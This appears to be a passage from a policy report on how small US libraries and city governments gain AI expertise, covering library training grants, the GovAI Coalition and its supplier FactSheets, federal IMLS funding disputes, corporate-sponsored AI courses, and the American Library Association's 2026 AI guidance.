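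Published costs are easiest to find for classes. In 2024 the Public Library Association (PLA) offered $10,000 each to 50 large libraries and $5,000 each to 50 small ones to run workshops on basic digital skills, aiming to reach more than 5,000 people, according to PLA (2024). The grants total $750,000, or at most $150 a learner if the libraries met the target. Technical advice costs more. Amsterdam paid Deloitte €35,000 for advice on its welfare model, Smart Check, which is enough to fund workshops at several small libraries.

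### Small libraries have hardly started

In March 2026 OCLC, a cooperative that provides shared catalogues and other services to libraries, emailed a survey to 5,670 directors of academic and public libraries in the United States and received 698 replies. OCLC's *What 698 library leaders are telling us about AI* reports that 54% of responding directors at small public libraries said their library had never discussed AI in a structured way, compared with 33% at medium-sized public libraries and 21% at large ones. No director of a major research library said so.

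Small-library directors also used AI less. Only 14% used it daily and 26% never did, while 67% of directors at major research libraries used it daily. Small-library directors were warier too, with 40% saying they were more concerned than excited about AI and 21% saying they were unsure. Across all libraries, only 7% of respondents said they gave staff clear direction on using AI.

Only 16% of the public library directors replied, and those with no interest in AI may have been more likely to ignore the email, so the survey could understate how many libraries have done nothing. Directors' own use of AI is also a poor guide to what a library can offer, since a director who never opens a chatbot may employ someone who teaches a good class on them. The question about discussions is more useful, because a library that has never discussed AI is unlikely to have decided what staff should do when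 a visitor wants to paste a refusal letter into ChatGPT.

At an online town hall that PLA held in January 2026, most attendees said that library users had asked staff about AI, and most said that their library had no AI policy, according to Information Today's *PLA Task Force Wrestles With the Upsides and Downsides of AI* (2026). In a PLA survey, librarians most wanted training resources, sample policies and training in information literacy. Brandy McNeil, then PLA's president, suggested that a policy should tell staff what they may help with, where to draw boundaries and what to do when unsure; even a library with two employees could write such a policy on one page.

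Training reaches a few people at a time. The Library of Michigan, the state library, offers a hands-on AI course for up to 24 public library workers, according to its *Public Library Artificial Intelligence (AI) Capacity Building Cohort*. A village library that sends its only full-time librarian gains someone who can teach the subject, but loses that skill when she changes jobs.

### Borrowing technologists

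Public-interest technology uses technical expertise to serve public bodies and communities rather than a market. In practice, a city often borrows experts it can't afford to employ.

A fellowship places a technologist or student in government, or on a government project, for a fixed period. A foundation, a university or the government pays for it. In June 2024 the contacts for San José's work on AI with other governments were its chief information officer, its privacy officer, one analyst and one fellow, according to GovAI Coalition (2024). Fellows at the Paragon Fellowship also worked on a method for San José to assess the risks of AI systems. Staff were meant to use it when buying software, in yearly audits and when software moved between departments. A city can keep using a written method after the fellows who drafted it leave, but it still needs an employee to carry out the yearly audits.

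Fellows sometimes stay in government. In 2014 technologists from the Presidential Innovation Fellows, an American federal programme, helped set up a permanent team called 18F. Other agencies paid it to build and repair their digital services, and it helped create Login.gov, the federal login. In March 2025 the Trump administration closed 18F and dismissed its staff, though the public still uses Login.gov.

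University clinics work like the legal clinics at law schools, where students take on real cases for clients who can't pay and a teacher checks their work. Some American universities run cybersecurity clinics that help small public bodies and non-profits, and in 2023 Google pledged $20 million to support them. A similar clinic for AI could test a town's welfare software or explain a supplier's test results to an ombudsman. The clinic can continue for decades, but the town would have to explain its system to each new group of students.

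A partnership has more lasting benefits if the institution's own staff learn to do the work. For example, the Queens library can keep running "We Are AI" without New York University because the facilitator does not need to be an expert.

### The GovAI Coalition

Cities can also share the work of writing policies and contracts. In 2023, staff in San José asked companies how their products used data and protected privacy, but the companies were reluctant to answer. Colleagues in other governments had the same complaint, so San José invited them to work together, according to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition*. About 50 agencies attended the first meeting that November.

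Within four months, members of the GovAI Coalition had written seven templates and guides, the coalition reports. They included a legal agreement for suppliers to sign, a plan for handling incidents, and the AI FactSheet, a set of questions for suppliers that the coalition likens to a food nutrition label. A town can copy these instead of paying a lawyer to write its own. The coalition says that by August 2025 members had also submitted more than 100 cooperative purchasing contracts, which other agencies can use to buy the same products.

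By April 2026 the coalition had more than 3,000 members from about 900 agencies. Membership carries few obligations, so these figures measure interest more than use. Members have written AI policies based on the templates, but nobody has shown how many residents those policies have protected from a bad system.

The templates still require staff who understand them. Under the GovAI Coalition's guide, an agency gives the supplier agreement to its purchasing team, the incident plan to its cybersecurity expert, and the policy manual to its AI expert, who then sets up regular meetings with everyone involved. A small town may have one person filling all these roles, or no one to fill them.

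Most of the labour has come from volunteers who also work in government. Unlike with fellowships, agencies keep the skills these volunteers gain for as long as the volunteers stay in their jobs. San José has led and supported the coalition. In 2024 its council approved the city's first AI budget allocation, which the city intended to spend on the coalition, according to StateTech's *San Jose Approves Its First AI Budget Allocation* (2024).

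On 7 April 2026, San José's city council voted unanimously to turn the GovAI Coalition into an independent non-profit. The Packard Foundation, a private charity, gave $150,000 for the change. Other charities were interested but didn't want to give money while a government ran the coalition, San José Spotlight reported from a city memo. Supporters also want dedicated staff to replace some of the volunteer work, according to StateScoop's *San Jose, California, city leaders vote to make AI coalition an independent*. The city also had reason to seek outside money because it faced a $56 million deficit and had frozen some hiring. The change adds nothing to the city's general fund costs, according to Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit*.

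Macasero reports in *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role* that the coalition also plans to raise money from paid events, training and corporate sponsorship. Sponsorship is awkward for a group that formed because companies would not answer its questions. Government officials will still sit on the board, which should help, but staff may find it harder to press suppliers for answers when those suppliers partly fund their salaries.

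### What suppliers wrote on the form

The FactSheet is the best-studied of the templates. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) is based on 39 FactSheets that suppliers had completed by October 2025 and on interviews with 19 people who wrote, requested or used them. Two researchers scored the answers to the form's 23 open questions from one to three, using a scale that the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, had designed for judging transparency in government AI.

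Suppliers were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score on this. But 22 got the lowest score on training data. One supplier wrote that it had trained its system on "tens of thousands of images" without identifying them. In 21 of the forms, suppliers gave no performance results, although 18 of these mentioned a way of measuring performance. Others gave an unsupported figure, such as 90% accuracy in internal tests.

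That 90% figure would be of little use to an official choosing software for welfare claims unless she also knew whose claims the supplier had tested, whether the errors were wrongful refusals or wrongful payments, and whether the test used her city's rules.

The interviews help explain the gaps. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable list, so suppliers treat them partly as advertising. They also worry that competitors will read anything they tell a government, because public records laws may force its release. Some can't say what data their product's model was trained on because another company built the model. Officials don't always want the details. One told the researchers, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know how the product solved the problem.

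Kuehnert and colleagues volunteered in the coalition while they studied it, which could have biased them in its favor, but they advise it not to certify products based on the form alone. They recommend that cities use the answers to start a conversation, then rely on independent audits, trials and their own tests. One official said a supplier had answered more openly because it knew the form wasn't a trap. But follow-up questions and trials take the staff time and expertise that the form was supposed to save.

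### Money that can stop

American public libraries get most of their money locally, but the state agencies that train and advise them depend more on federal funding. The Institute of Museum and Library Services (IMLS) is the only federal agency dedicated to funding libraries. Its grants provide about 30% of the Kansas State Library's budget, according to *Kansas librarians tell their story* (Nomer, 2026).

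On 14 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to dismantle the Institute of Museum and Library Services (IMLS). The agency cancelled grants and moved to lay off nearly all its staff. The American Library Association (ALA) and a public employees' union sued, and 21 states brought a separate case, according to ALA's *Restore IMLS*. The states won a permanent ruling on 21 November, and by 3 December IMLS had reinstated all the grants. Libraries that had been winding down their projects could get their funding back and request more time or staffing changes, according to Publishers Weekly's *IMLS Restores Competitive Grant Funding* (2025). A library that had laid off its digital skills teacher in the spring would still have had to hire one again.

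In ALA's announcement of a settlement (ALA, 2026), Sam Helmick, then its president, said that libraries across the country had cut hours, staff and services during the dispute, including support for jobseekers and older people. ALA was a party to the case and had reason to stress the harm, but a resident struggling with an online claim would use these services.

Congress then funded the agency again in the 2026 budget, which Trump signed on 3 February. Its library programmes received $212.5 million, an increase of $1.4 million, according to American Libraries' *Federal Funding for Libraries Prevails* (2026). That included $181.4 million for the states and $10 million for training librarians, according to Cornelisen's *LSTA 2026 funding secured!* (2026). The agency's total budget, which also covers museums, fell by $3.0 million to $291.8 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's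 *National Foundation on the Arts and Humanities*. In April the administration dropped its appeal against the states and settled with ALA and the union, agreeing to make no further staff cuts.

The settlement doesn't oblige Congress to keep funding the agency. By October the administration had proposed cutting its budget to almost nothing for 2027. A House committee has backed level funding, but neither chamber has passed the bill, and the temporary law funding the government expires on 11 December 2026, according to American Libraries' *What the Election Results Mean for Libraries* (2026). Libraries had to apply for the agency's 2027 grants by 13 November, before they knew whether there would be any money.

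Federal grants can also serve an administration's policy goals. In February 2026 IMLS announced that it had awarded about $4.2 million to eight projects on AI in museums and libraries, and presented them as support for Trump's AI Action Plan (IMLS, *Institute of Museum and Library Services Awards Over $4.1 Million*, 2026). Applicants who want to teach people how to question a government's use of AI may reasonably be unsure whether to say so in their proposals.

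### Should libraries take technology companies' money?

Companies have paid for libraries' digital work for years. AT&T contributed $2.7 million to an effort that included workshops run by the Public Library Association (PLA), and by December 2024 PLA had chosen more than 130 libraries in 42 states to host them (PLA, 2024). Microsoft's charitable arm gave $400,000 in 2019 for equipment and training in rural libraries (PLA, *Public Library Association expands access to technology and digital skills training*, 2019). PLA and Microsoft have since announced free AI training for public library workers, according to PLA's page on AI.

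Google gives Georgia's library cardholders free access to its AI courses, including one on writing prompts and using AI at work (Google's *We're partnering with the Georgia Public Library Service* (2026)). In New Jersey, five library systems are joining a Microsoft-supported network that supplies them with an AI curriculum and training (Education Awards' *New Jersey launches library based AI literacy network*).

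A small library that turns down a company's course may have no other course available. Visitors will use chatbots whether or not librarians understand them, and American Libraries reported that Hanegan, a panellist at ALA's June 2026 conference, warned that people would come to harm without librarians' guidance. Company money can also pay for things that are useful whoever provides them, such as the internet hotspots that rural libraries lent out with Microsoft's help.

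The main risk is probably what the courses leave out. A company that sells AI benefits when people learn to write better prompts, but it has little reason to teach them to challenge a decision that software helped to make. Microsoft also sells to governments, and New York's business chatbot ran on its cloud platform. A librarian trained by Microsoft might have to help a shopkeeper misled by that chatbot, and although she might do it well, nobody would have funded training for that task.

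A library can reduce this risk without refusing the money. It can publish the terms, choose the teaching materials itself, use several companies' products in class and ask for money towards staff rather than a ready-made course. It could also add a session on decision letters to the company's course on chatbots. Small libraries need the help more than large ones but find it harder to bargain for such terms.

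### Permission to refuse

ALA's council approved national guidance on AI on 28 June 2026 (ALA, 2026). A 30-member working group wrote it to help libraries draw up their own policies. ALA plans to revise it as technology and the law change, and will offer online training in how to use it.

In the text that went to the council, ALA (2026) recommends that libraries review an AI system against their professional values, the law, community needs and the effects on workers. Reviewers should identify the system's public purpose, benefits, risks and safeguards, whether the library has enough staff, and what alternatives it has to AI. The same review applies to AI features in other software, which matters because a supplier may add one to a catalogue the library already uses. The guidance does not require libraries to adopt or avoid AI, but it does say that AI must not replace staff judgement or accountability.

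An April draft of ALA's *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries* (2026) described values to guide how libraries "adopt and use AI". The final version is more open to refusal, referring to how library workers "evaluate, use, limit, refuse, remove, or discontinue" AI systems. Librarians can now cite their national association when they want to turn down a free tool or stop using one the library has already accepted.

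A proper review of a supplier's data practices takes time, though, and a librarian who runs a branch alone is unlikely to do one. A state library could review each supplier once for all the small libraries it serves, if it still has the staff.
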